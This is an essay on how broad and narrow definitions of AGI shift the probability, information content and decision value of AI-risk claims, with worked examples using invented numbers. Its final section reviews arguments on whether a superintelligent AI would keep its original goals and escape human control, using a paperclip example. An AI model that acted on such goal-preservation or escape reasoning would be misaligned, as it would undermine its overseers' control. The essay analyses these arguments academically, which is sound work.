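# How broad and narrow definitions of AGI change the probability and the usefulness of claims about AI risk

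## What AGI means and when a definition of it is broad

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, unlike a program that can only play chess. Researchers, companies and forecasters have never agreed on a definition, and the disagreement starts to matter when someone predicts when AGI will arrive or what harm it could cause.

The probability of the claim "AGI will exist by 2030" depends on what AGI means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared AGI already here in 2023, because the language models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026). On their definition the claim is nearly certain, because AGI already exists. Surveys of AI researchers often use a different concept, high-level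 machine intelligence (HLMI), which means unaided machines that do every task, including plumbing and nursing, better and more cheaply than human workers. If AGI means HLMI, the claim is doubtful, because respondents to a 2023 survey gave HLMI even odds of existing by 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND. AI has advanced quickly since that survey, but no machine yet does the whole range of physical work.

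A definition of AGI is broad, or inclusive, if it requires so little that many possible systems would satisfy it, and narrow, or demanding, if it requires so much that few would. The 2023 definition is broad and HLMI is narrow.

### Where the term came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in a paper about war, Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud used it for AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. His examples included running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. Such systems did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious.

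The term "AGI" spread from a book title. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, he said in MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (A 2026 Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote dates the suggestion to 2001.) In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel gives two reasons for not choosing the obvious alternative, "strong AI": it implies that everyone else's AI is weak, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He concedes that "general" is imperfect too, since every real system will be better at some problems than at others.

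The new name mainly marked a contrast with other research. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who recalls that researchers adopted it out of frustration with projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue, which they felt no longer aimed at broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in the field at the time, remembers it as a pejorative for everybody else's research. In both accounts, the term named an ambition. People can share an ambition without agreeing on exactly what would count as achieving it, but anyone who forecasts AGI or warns of it needs that definition.

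### Definitions in use

Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI, which differ in what they require as well as in how hard they are to meet. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) sort definitions by the choices behind them: whether only paid work counts, whether a system needs to act in the physical world, and whether it matters how a system gets its results. They argue that each choice reflects somebody's view of what is worth building. The table lists six definitions that recur in the debate.

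| Definition | What a system must do to qualify | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Work with high autonomy and outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Which work counts, and how much is "most" |
| Google DeepMind's levels (2023) | Perform a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, at one of five grades of skill | Which tasks, and how many make a system general |
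| Chollet | Acquire new skills efficiently, allowing for prior knowledge and experience | The score at which a system would count as AGI |
| HLMI | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, unaided | How anyone would check every task |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | How many exceptions "virtually" permits |
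| Transformative AI | Change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Which abilities would bring this about |

The DeepMind levels are a scale that includes both broad and narrow definitions of AGI. The lowest grade, "Emerging", requires only the skill of an unskilled human or slightly more, and the DeepMind researchers placed ChatGPT there. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises the top grade as a system that outperforms every human. Reporting that a model "is AGI on DeepMind's definition" is therefore not very informative without the grade.

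François Chollet, who designs visual puzzles to test AI, defines intelligence differently from the others, as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" (quoted in *agi (disambiguation)*). He argues that developers can make a system skilled at any particular task with enough training data, so a high score on a familiar test is poor evidence that the system can handle unfamiliar tasks. By his measure, a system that could do most paid work because of vast training might still score badly, while a very quick learner that had so far read almost nothing might score well even though it couldn't yet do a paid job.

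Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, so a system could qualify while lacking much of what people can do. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has had more than one definition. An earlier survey used the term for machines that could match or beat an ordinary person in most jobs, which is a much lower bar than doing every task better than human workers.

These definitions therefore can't all be ranked in a single order from easy to hard. One definition is strictly broader than another only if every system that meets the narrower one also meets the broader one. This is true of the grades on the DeepMind scale, but not of transformative AI and Chollet's measure, because a system could meet either one without meeting the other. Calling one of those two "broader" can only mean something looser, such as that more of the systems people are likely to build would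 meet it.

### Three meanings of "breadth"

In discussions of AGI, "broad" and "narrow" can describe the range of tasks a system can do, the range of systems a definition admits, and sometimes how loosely the definition's boundary is drawn. A definition can be broad in one sense and narrow in another. For example, a definition that requires a system to do a wider range of tasks usually admits fewer systems.

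The G in AGI refers to the range of tasks a system can attempt, which is separate from its skill at them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else, while the first large language models were barely articulate but would attempt almost any request in words. The 2023 DeepMind scheme has only two categories for this range, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that generality comes in degrees and proposed five levels of it.

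A definition of AGI can be a list of tasks, all of which a system must be able to do. If the tasks are translating a contract and writing a computer program, many current systems qualify. If the list also includes making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, a test often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, nearly all of those systems fail. Adding a task can't let more systems qualify, since any system that does all three tasks also does the first two. So the more general a system has to be to meet a definition, the narrower the definition is. Removing tasks makes a definition broader. Mitchell describes how, when machines kept struggling to handle objects, common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks and came to cover only what a person could do at a computer, so more systems could qualify.

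Definitions that require a system to do "most" of the tasks on a list are an exception, because a longer list can let in systems that failed before. A system that can do one task out of three fails, but if two more tasks that it can do are added, it can do three out of five and passes. The definition in OpenAI's charter has this form, so how demanding it is depends partly on what counts as economically valuable work at the time.

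These senses are easy to confuse. Prediction platforms have to write resolution criteria, the rules that decide how a forecasting question is settled. Sarma and colleagues observe that writing these criteria narrows the target compared with broader conceptions of AGI. They add that "narrower targets are easier to achieve", so the platforms' dates are probably earlier than those from surveys. A narrow target here is one that requires less, so more systems can meet it, and its definition is therefore broad in the sense that it admits more systems. The reasoning about dates is sound, but a reader who takes "narrow" to mean that fewer systems qualify will understand the quoted claim backwards.

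The same passage also involves the third sense, vagueness, because the platforms remove it when they write criteria. A vague definition has borderline cases that it does not settle. "Human-level intelligence" is the standard example. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that nobody has fixed which tasks it refers to, how to combine performance across them, or how much time and computing power a system may use. Removing vagueness need not make a target easier to meet. For example, "runs a hospital for a year without human staff" is far more concrete than "human-level intelligence" but also very hard to satisfy. A platform's target becomes easier only where the platform drops requirements it cannot check.

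A definition can thus be broad without being vague. "Any program that scores at least half marks on this published exam" would include many systems and leave hardly any in doubt. The definition that uses the best human experts as its benchmark is narrow but still somewhat vague. Few systems would come near it, but one that beat the top professionals at 95 percent of cognitive tasks might or might not count as doing "virtually all" of them. Listing the tasks and setting a pass mark would settle such cases, though people could still disagree about how high the pass mark should be.

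### Jaggedness

The choice among definitions would matter less if AI abilities all rose together. A system that reached the human average in arithmetic would reach it at about the same time in conversation, planning and housework, so it would meet several of the definitions in the table within a short period. When the term was new, it was natural enough to imagine progress this way, with "human-level" as a line that a machine would cross once.

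Actual progress has been uneven, with AI systems strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) described systems that had improved greatly at mathematics, coding and science, yet could lose their way in a long project after a simple error and could not work with robotic components to do housework. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly uneven profile using tests adapted from human psychology.

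*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how uneven a model's abilities are. For each task, the method subtracts the human average from the model's score and divides by the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how much people differ. It caps the result at, for example, three in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman ability does not dominate the measure. People's abilities are uneven too, but because the method compares models with human performance, a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people counts as smooth.

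Their worked example has two tasks and two Google models from 2025:

| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 above | 1.02 below | 0.49 above |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 above | 0.47 above | 1.38 above |

The figures are standard deviations above or below the human average. Morris and colleagues offer them only to illustrate the method, and two tasks are far too few to judge a model by, but they show how definitions can disagree. One person might call a system AGI if it beats the human average on the two tasks combined, while another might require it to beat the human average on each. Gemini 2.5 Pro meets the first definition but not the second, while Gemini 3 Pro meets both. The two definitions would always agree for a perfectly smooth model, but here they are met one model generation apart, even though they use the same tasks and human baseline.

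The definitions in actual use differ for the same reason. A definition that requires a system to do everything excludes one that fails at a single task, whereas a definition that requires it to do most things may still include it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cognitive test of the strict kind. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compares a system on each with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. By this standard, a system that lags behind people in even one faculty has failed to match the generality of human intelligence. HLMI is stricter still because it includes manual work, so its date depends on robotics, unlike the date of an AI that matches the best experts at cognitive tasks.

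Jaggedness also helps explain why well-informed people disagree about the same system. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) notes that some observers judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, and that this choice is related to how much they expect of the technology. The business scholar Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), declined to say whether the leading models of spring 2025 were AGI and settled on the term "Jagged AGI".

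Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, expects the unevenness to last. The two Gemini models provide slight evidence against this, since the newer one improved most where the older one was weak, but the comparison covers only two tasks. If Toner is right, years could pass between the first system to satisfy a broad definition of AGI and the first to satisfy a narrow one.

### The two premises of a risk argument

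Arguments that AGI is dangerous generally have two parts. The arrival premise is that somebody will build AGI, usually by some date. The hazard premise is about how likely a catastrophe is if they do. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the probability that AGI arrives and catastrophe follows:

P(AGI and catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe, given AGI)

Gubrud's 1997 paper makes one claim about when AGI might arrive and another about its danger, and his definition of AGI connects them. He extrapolated the growth of computing power and thought that AGI might come within the first few decades of the twenty-first century. He argued that a state with AGI could automate its arms production and its forces, so rivals of roughly equal strength would feel pressure to build up first and perhaps to strike first. Because AGI in his sense can replace people throughout industrial and military operations,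 it would remove what he saw as the main limit on arms races, which is that they need people, who tire, make mistakes and resist being sent to war.

The argument fails if "AGI" changes meaning between its premises. Sarma and colleagues note that a system could excel in many cognitive domains, and so qualify as AGI on an economic definition, without independently pursuing goals, which is the source of many safety concerns. Someone who took the arrival premise from Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who counted the language models of 2023 as AGI, and the hazard premise from Gubrud would be switching definitions. Each premise might be true under its own definition, but the conclusion would not follow, because the systems that had arrived could not run a mine or plan a war.

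## Why a statement that says more is less likely to be true

Narrowing the definition of AGI makes the claim that AGI will exist by 2030 less probable, or at best leaves its probability unchanged. This follows from the rules of probability alone. "It will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday" has more content than "It will rain on Friday" because it also rules out a wet Saturday. It is also less likely to be true, because two things have to happen instead of one.

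### The basic result

A statement A entails a statement B if B must be true whenever A is. There are then two ways for B to be true: either A is true as well, or B is true without A. These can't both happen, so their probabilities add up:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B without A)

The last term can't be negative, so P(A) is at most P(B).

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.9 that some system will meet a broad definition of AGI by 2030, and 0.3 that some system will meet a narrow one. Suppose too that any system meeting the narrow definition would also meet the broad one. The difference, 0.6, is the probability that by 2030 AI has met the broad definition and not the narrow one. A forecaster who gave the narrow claim the higher number would in effect be giving that outcome a negative probability. (Both numbers are invented, and the examples below keep using them.)

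Adding a requirement to a definition of AGI can't raise the probability that a system will meet the definition, but it doesn't always lower it. If the definition also required the system to run on electricity, the probability would hardly change, because everybody already expects that. This result applies only when the two claims share the same date and evidence and one entails the other, so it can't be used to compare the probability of transformative AI with that of AGI by Chollet's measure.

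In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, the philosopher of science Karl Popper used four possible laws of astronomy to show the ways a statement can say more. The strongest law was that all orbits of heavenly bodies are circles. It implies that all orbits of planets are circles, since planets are heavenly bodies, and that all orbits of heavenly bodies are ellipses, since a circle is a kind of ellipse. Each of these three laws implies the weakest, that all orbits of planets are ellipses.

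The statement "all heavenly bodies move in ellipses" says more if "ellipses" is narrowed to "circles", but less if "heavenly bodies" is narrowed to "planets". The effect of narrowing a term therefore depends on where it appears in the sentence. A narrower definition of AGI makes "AGI will exist by 2030" rule out more, but makes "every AGI would be dangerous" rule out less, because the claim covers fewer systems. A risk argument uses the term in both ways, so narrowing the definition can make one premise less likely and the other more likely.

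### Popper's case against aiming at high probability

Popper argued that scientists who want knowledge to grow can't also aim to make their theories as probable as possible. Knowledge grows when people replace theories with others that rule out more, as when Newton replaced separate laws for planets and falling bodies with a single theory of gravity. Theories with more content are less probable, in the sense of the basic result, so nobody can fully pursue both aims. *Theory Assessment and Coherence* (Brössel 2008) quotes Popper's warning that "a hypothesis may be very probable simply because it tells us nothing". Someone who cared only about probability would do best to assert tautologies such as "AGI will arrive by 2030 or it won't".

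Popper wanted theories with high content that had survived serious attempts to refute them. He compared theories by their potential falsifiers, the possible observations that would contradict them. A theory with more potential falsifiers is easier to refute, so it is more impressive if it survives. He returned to the argument in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), adding that scientists also want truth, but only if it is interesting.

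By this standard, "somebody will build AGI one day" has no empirical content, however narrow the definition. No observation could refute it, because somebody could still build AGI later. Adding "by 2030" makes the claim refutable, provided that people can tell in 2030 whether a qualifying system exists. If the definition is vague and the best system of 2030 is a borderline case, forecasters could agree on everything the system can do and still disagree about whether the prediction failed.

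### Changing a definition to save a prediction

Anyone can protect a theory from refutation by changing what its words mean. One of Popper's examples was the statement that lead melts at about 335°C. Some philosophers treated this melting point as part of the definition of lead. If they were right, no experiment could refute the statement, because a metal that was otherwise like lead but melted at another temperature would not be lead.

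Popper allowed scientists to change a definition when the change was useful, but he held that they then had a new theory, which they must examine afresh. He ruled out quiet changes in how people use a word. He admitted that logic alone can't detect when someone is protecting a theory this way, since the same set of sentences can be treated as a testable theory or as a set of definitions. His rule is therefore a decision about how scientists should behave when evidence counts against a theory.

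Forecasters of AGI face the same temptation. Suppose someone predicts AGI by 2030 on the narrow definition, and in 2031 argues that a system which met only the broad one was AGI. This forecaster made a claim with a probability of 0.3 and is taking credit for one with a probability of 0.9. A sceptic who predicts "There will be no AGI by 2030" on the broad definition can also switch if the prediction fails, because the same sentence has a probability of 0.1 on the broad definition and 0.7 on the narrow one.

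Either of them might have good reasons for the new definition, because people learn what matters about a technology partly by watching it develop. Under Popper's rule, they may change the definition openly as long as they judge the old forecast by the old definition.

### Measuring content

Popper mostly compared theories without putting numbers on their content. The philosophers Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, worked out measures of it for a very simple language. Their running example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. There are 64 possible results. "The first person is a young man and the second a young woman" fits four of them, so it rules out 60. They identified the content of a sentence with the possibilities it rules out, and measured the amount in two ways:

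cont(h) = 1 − P(h)

inf(h) = −log₂ P(h)

The unit of inf is the bit, and a claim carries one more bit each time its probability halves. If all 64 results are equally likely, the census sentence has a probability of 1/16, a cont of about 0.94 and an inf of 4 bits. The same formulas give these figures for the two AGI claims and for the two extremes:

| Claim | Probability | cont | inf, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
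| A tautology | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AGI by 2030, broad definition | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| AGI by 2030, narrow definition | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.74 |
| A contradiction | 0 | 1 | Infinite |

The narrow claim has seven times the content of the broad one by the first measure and more than eleven times by the second. Both measures always rank claims in the same order, so the choice of measure affects only how large the differences look.

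Carnap and Bar-Hillel kept both measures because they found that ordinary intuitions about information conflict. Suppose a listener learns several independent facts in turn, each with probability 1/2. The cont of the first is 1/2, but the second adds only 1/4 and the third 1/8, which seems wrong for unrelated facts. With inf, each fact adds one bit. But inf also gives a strange result when two statements each leave open 32 of 64 equally likely possibilities and have only one possibility in common. Each statement carries one bit, yet together they carry six. Carnap and Bar-Hillel found this acceptable on reflection, since the pair leaves only one possibility open while each statement alone leaves 32.

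There is a complication in applying the measures to forecasts. The probabilities in the original theory are logical ones, fixed before any evidence comes in, whereas a forecaster's 0.9 already reflects years of news about AI. Carnap and Bar-Hillel also defined a relative version of inf that uses the probability given the evidence. So 0.15 bits is what a listener with the forecaster's evidence would gain on learning that the broad claim is true. (Relative cont has an extra factor, but it is the same for both claims, so the ratio of seven to one is unaffected.)

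How much people learn from a claim therefore depends on what they already know. Someone who knew in 2023 what language models could do, and who used Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition of AGI, would have learned nothing about AI from their statement that AGI already existed, though they might have learned how the pair used the word.

A statement can also have far more content than the speaker has in mind. Another common account defines a statement's content as everything that follows from it, which gives the same ordering as counting the possibilities it rules out. Some philosophers object that a theory can have consequences nobody thought of until years later, so these can't be part of what the theory asserts. Miller (2023), in *Logical Content and Its Malcontents*, replies that they were part of the theory all along, whether or not anybody knew it. If Miller is right, a person who predicts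 HLMI has also predicted machines that are better than people at midwifery and repairing old roofs. A forecaster who has never considered such jobs may give the prediction too high a probability.

### Why content alone cannot be the goal

A contradiction, in the bottom row of the table, rules out every possibility and so has the most content. This is a problem for anyone who wants a claim to have as much content as possible. The claim that AGI will arrive is a contradiction if the definition of AGI has conflicting requirements, such as a machine that outperforms every human at chess and loses to some of them. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result and said that a contradiction "is too informative to be true". They were measuring how much a sentence asserts, whether or not it is true.

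The philosopher Luciano Floridi called this the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox and proposed that a statement has to be true to count as information at all. In *Verisimilitude and strongly semantic information*, Cevolani (2011) compares this proposal with theories of verisimilitude, or closeness to the truth, an idea that Popper introduced in 1963. A statement is close to the truth if it asserts a lot and much of what it asserts is true, so a bold claim that is slightly wrong can be closer to the truth than a cautious one that is right. For example, if a system meeting the narrow definition arrived in January 2031, the forecast "by the end of 2030" would be false, but most people would think it a better forecast than "at some point in the next thousand years".

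### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. They accept the mathematics behind Popper's argument, which is just the probability calculus, but deny that it gives anyone a reason to believe improbable things. A person's confidence that AGI will arrive by 2030 on the narrow definition should be 0.3 if the evidence supports that figure, however interesting the claim would be if true. How informative a claim is matters instead when choosing what to assert, investigate or ask.

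Popper pointed out that a claim can be probable without having any support from the evidence. Suppose a counter is equally likely to be blue, green, red or yellow, and we learn that it isn't yellow. The probability that it is blue rises from 1/4 to 1/3, while the probability that it isn't red falls from 3/4 to 2/3. The evidence therefore supports "blue" and counts against "not red", yet "not red" is still twice as probable as "blue".

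A Bayesian measure proposed by Shogenji, which Brössel defends as a way to assess theories, divides the probability of a claim after the evidence by its probability before. It gives 4/3 for "blue" and 8/9 for "not red". For AGI, a year of rapid progress might triple the probability of the narrow claim from 0.1 to 0.3 while raising that of the broad claim only from 0.6 to 0.9. By this measure, the progress would support the narrow claim more strongly, though that claim would still probably be false.

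Several philosophers have tried to state how someone deciding what to assert should trade off truth against information. Brössel adopts two conditions, largely from the philosopher Franz Huber. As evidence accumulates, a good measure must eventually rank true theories above false ones and, among true theories, rank those with more content higher. Huber also required that a more informative theory rank higher if it is only slightly less plausible.

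Isaac Levi gave an explicit formula in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). His ranking amounts to adding the probability of a claim to its content, multiplied by a weight q for how much the speaker cares about information:

score(h) = P(h) + q × content(h)

Levi measured a claim's content here as the share of the relevant possibilities it rules out, which Cevolani calls a uniform measure. He limited q to at most 1 so that a false answer could never be worth more than a true one. The AGI example has three possibilities for 2030: AI has not met even the broad definition (0.1), has met only the broad one (0.6), or has met both (0.3). The scores are as follows.

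| Claim | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tautology | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AI meets the broad definition | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.23 |
| AI meets the broad definition but not the narrow one | 0.60 | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| AI meets the narrow definition | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| A contradiction | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A speaker who cares only about being right should assert the tautology. One who also cares moderately about information should assert the broad claim, and one who cares about information as much as Levi allows should add that AI will not meet the narrow definition. The narrow claim is never the best choice, because "broad but not narrow" rules out just as much and is twice as likely. Valuing information therefore does not by itself favour predicting the most demanding kind of AGI, since denying that it will come can also be informative.

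A weakness of the formula is that its scores depend on how one divides the possibilities. If the middle outcome were split in two, every score that counts it would change. A speaker can't avoid this by using 1 − P(h) as the content, because the tautology would then have the highest score for any q below 1. Popper likewise thought that any numerical scale of content must be partly arbitrary.

Listeners may make a similar trade-off when they judge an estimate. Suppose a government spent $22.5 billion on education in one year, and one person had guessed "$18 to 20 billion" and another "$20 to 40 billion". Only the wider range is right, but a listener might still call the narrower one the better estimate.

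Preferring the narrow range wouldn't be foolish, since its midpoint is off by $3.5 billion, compared with $7.5 billion for the wide range. But if listeners prefer a precise answer that is slightly wrong to a vague one that is correct, a forecaster who wants attention may benefit from being more specific than the evidence warrants.

### Which questions are informative to ask

The narrow claim carries more information than the broad one if it turns out to be true. It doesn't follow that a narrower definition always makes for a more informative question, because the answer may be no. Before asking, one can only work out the expected information, which is the information in each answer weighted by its probability:

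H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For the broad definition, "yes" would carry 0.15 bits and "no" 3.32 bits. The "no" would be a great surprise, but it has only one chance in ten, so the expected information is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. Here is the same calculation for other probabilities:

| Probability of "yes" | Bits if "yes" | Bits if "no" | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|---|
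| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.74 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The expected information from learning whether a claim is true is greatest when the claim has a 50 percent probability, and it falls equally as the probability moves toward 0 or 100 percent. Asking whether AI will meet a definition by 2030 is therefore as uninformative when the definition is so narrow that the chance is 1 percent as when it is so broad that the chance is 99 percent, because in both cases the asker is already nearly sure of the answer.

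No definition therefore stays the most informative one. As AI improves, some system becomes more likely to meet a given definition by a given date, so the answer to the question may go from almost certainly no, to uncertain, to almost certainly yes. Changing the date while keeping the definition also changes how informative the question is. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) even odds of existing by 2047. For someone who shared their view, the answer to "Will HLMI exist by 2047?" would have provided one full bit of information, while the answer to the same question about 2030 would have provided less.

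A forecaster can give a probability for each definition instead of choosing one. Giving 0.9 for the broad definition and 0.3 for the narrow one is more informative than giving either number alone, and it lets listeners work out the 0.6 probability that the claim is true only on the broad definition.

### Information and usefulness

Bits measure how much an answer reduces uncertainty, whether or not anybody needs to know it. The result of a coin toss in another city gives one bit of information and is of no use to most people. Learning an answer is useful for a decision only if at least one possible answer would change the person's choice. Decision theorists measure this usefulness by the value of information, which is how much better the person can expect to do by deciding after hearing the answer instead of before.

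Suppose a government could spend $2 million on a programme that would fully prevent a $10 million loss if AI met the narrow definition by 2030. At a probability of 0.3, the expected loss without the programme is $3 million, so the government should pay for it. If the government could learn in advance whether AI would meet the definition, it would have only a 0.3 chance of needing the programme, and its expected cost would fall to $0.6 million. That knowledge is therefore worth $1.4 million.

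Now suppose the government could learn only whether AI will meet the broad definition. If the answer was yes, the probability of the narrow outcome would rise to 1/3 and the government would still buy the programme. If the answer was no, which has a probability of 0.1, the loss couldn't happen and the government would save $2 million. Learning the answer is therefore worth $0.2 million on average. It provides about half as many expected bits as the answer to the narrow question but is worth only a seventh as much, because the loss depends on the narrow definition. If the loss depended on the broad definition instead, it would be better to ask the broad question. If the programme was worth running for other reasons, neither answer would change the government's decision, so both would be worth nothing.

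A question can also be very useful while having little expected information. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 0.01 and would cost $1 billion, and the same $2 million would prevent it. The expected loss without the programme is $10 million, so the government should again pay. Knowing in advance whether the outcome would happen would save the government $2 million 99 percent of the time, which is worth $1.98 million. That is more than the answer about the narrow definition was worth, although the expected information is only 0.08 bits, compared with 0.88.

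## What widening the definition does to a risk argument

Widening the definition of AGI makes an existence claim such as "Some AGI will exist by 2030" more probable, or at least no less so, because more systems qualify and only one has to exist for the claim to be true. It makes a universal claim such as "Every AGI would be dangerous" less probable, because the claim has to cover more systems and a single harmless one makes it false.

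On Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, the existence claim is true, but "Every AGI causes a catastrophe" is false, because the language models they counted as AGI have not caused one. On Gubrud's much more demanding definition, no AGI exists yet, so there is no example to settle either claim.

A wide definition also makes the sceptics' claim that "No AGI would be dangerous" harder to defend. Like "Every AGI would be dangerous", it has to be true of every system the definition covers, and a wide definition covers more systems.

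| Claim | What widening the definition does to its probability |
|---|---|
| Some AGI will exist by 2030 | Raises it or leaves it unchanged |
| Some AGI would be dangerous | Raises it or leaves it unchanged |
| Every AGI would be dangerous | Lowers it or leaves it unchanged |
| No AGI would be dangerous | Lowers it or leaves it unchanged |

The hazard premise of a risk argument usually gives the chance of a catastrophe if somebody builds AGI. This chance is an average over the kinds of AGI they might build. Widening the definition lowers the average if the added systems are safer than those already covered, and raises it if they are more dangerous.

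### A worked example

Call the broad definition from the earlier examples B and the narrow one N. AI again has a probability of 0.9 of meeting B by 2030 and 0.3 of meeting N. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent if AI meets N and 1 percent if it meets B without meeting N. The total risk is then 6.6 percent:

Risk through N: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

Risk through B without N: 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006

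Total risk through B: 0.06 + 0.006 = 0.066

Someone who defines AGI as B needs a hazard premise for B as a whole, which is the total risk divided by the probability of B:

P(catastrophe, given B) = 0.066 / 0.9 ≈ 0.073

This is a weighted average of 20 percent and 1 percent. It is closer to 1 percent because AI that meets B is twice as likely to fall short of N as to meet it.

| | AGI means N | AGI means B |
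|---|---|---|
| Arrival premise | 30% | 90% |
| Hazard premise | 20% | 7.3% |
| Risk from AGI | 6% | 6.6% |

Widening the definition triples the probability in the arrival premise and cuts the probability in the hazard premise by almost two-thirds, so their product rises only slightly. The increase of 0.6 percentage points comes from the less dangerous systems that B also covers. The choice of definition changes how much of the danger people count as coming from AGI but leaves the total danger the same.

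### Switching definitions

A speaker who switches definitions mistakenly takes one premise from each column. They might argue that AGI is 90 percent likely, with B in mind, and that AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, with N in mind. Multiplying the two gives 18 percent, about three times the answer from using either definition consistently.

The mistake overstates the risk through N by a factor of three, because P(B) is three times P(N). The error is therefore largest when AI is almost certain to meet the broad definition and unlikely to meet the narrow one. If P(N) were 0.03, with P(B) unchanged, the same mistake would overstate the risk through N by a factor of thirty.

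The speaker has left out a premise, which is the probability that AI meets N if it meets B. With that premise included, the calculation is:

P(B) × P(N, given B) × P(catastrophe, given N) = 0.9 × 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.06

Some people think that AI meeting a broad definition would soon lead to AI meeting a narrow one, perhaps by speeding up AI research. They can assign a higher probability to this step, but they need evidence for it.

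The 18 percent figure would also be correct if the extra requirements in N had nothing to do with danger. The policy paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that AI systems may threaten national security without qualifying as AGI "because they cannot fold clothes or drive cars". If folding clothes were all that separated N from B, systems that met only B would be as dangerous as those that also met N. The hazard premise would then be 20 percent on both definitions, and the total risk would be 18 percent.

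Sceptics can switch definitions in the other direction. A sceptic might use the narrow definition, N, to say that AGI probably won't arrive by 2030, but estimate its danger using the average for the broad definition, B, which includes many fairly safe systems. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.3 × 0.073, or about 2 percent, which is a third of the true total.

A sceptic who uses N consistently can still understate the danger by treating the risk through N as the total risk. In the original example, this omits only 0.6 percentage points. If folding clothes were the only difference between the definitions, it would omit 12 of the 18 percentage points.

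### The charge about "intelligence"

The most detailed charge of equivocation against the case for AI risk concerns the word "intelligence". In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct the standard argument from two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis).

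Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about superintelligence concerns general intelligence, the kind people have, but at a higher level. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. They mark the word with a "g" or an "i" in each premise to show the difference, and then try using a single meaning in both.

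Müller and Cannon doubt the orthogonality thesis if both premises refer to general intelligence. People can question their goals and revise them on moral grounds, so a machine that far surpassed people should be able to as well. If both premises refer to instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would escape human control. A chess program may be unbeatable and still have no information about the world beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to take into account things like its electricity supply or its opponent's psychology. They see no reason why a machine that could do this would stop short of questioning its goals.

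Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine may well reflect on its goal, but it will evaluate any alternative by the goal it already has. If its goal is to make paperclips and it considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and will usually keep its original goal.

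Häggström concedes that this reply fails if three disputed claims are all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent machine could discover them, and that knowing them would make it act on them. Even then, people would be safe only if the true morality favoured their survival. He doubts that all three claims are true and concludes that the possibility that they are lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

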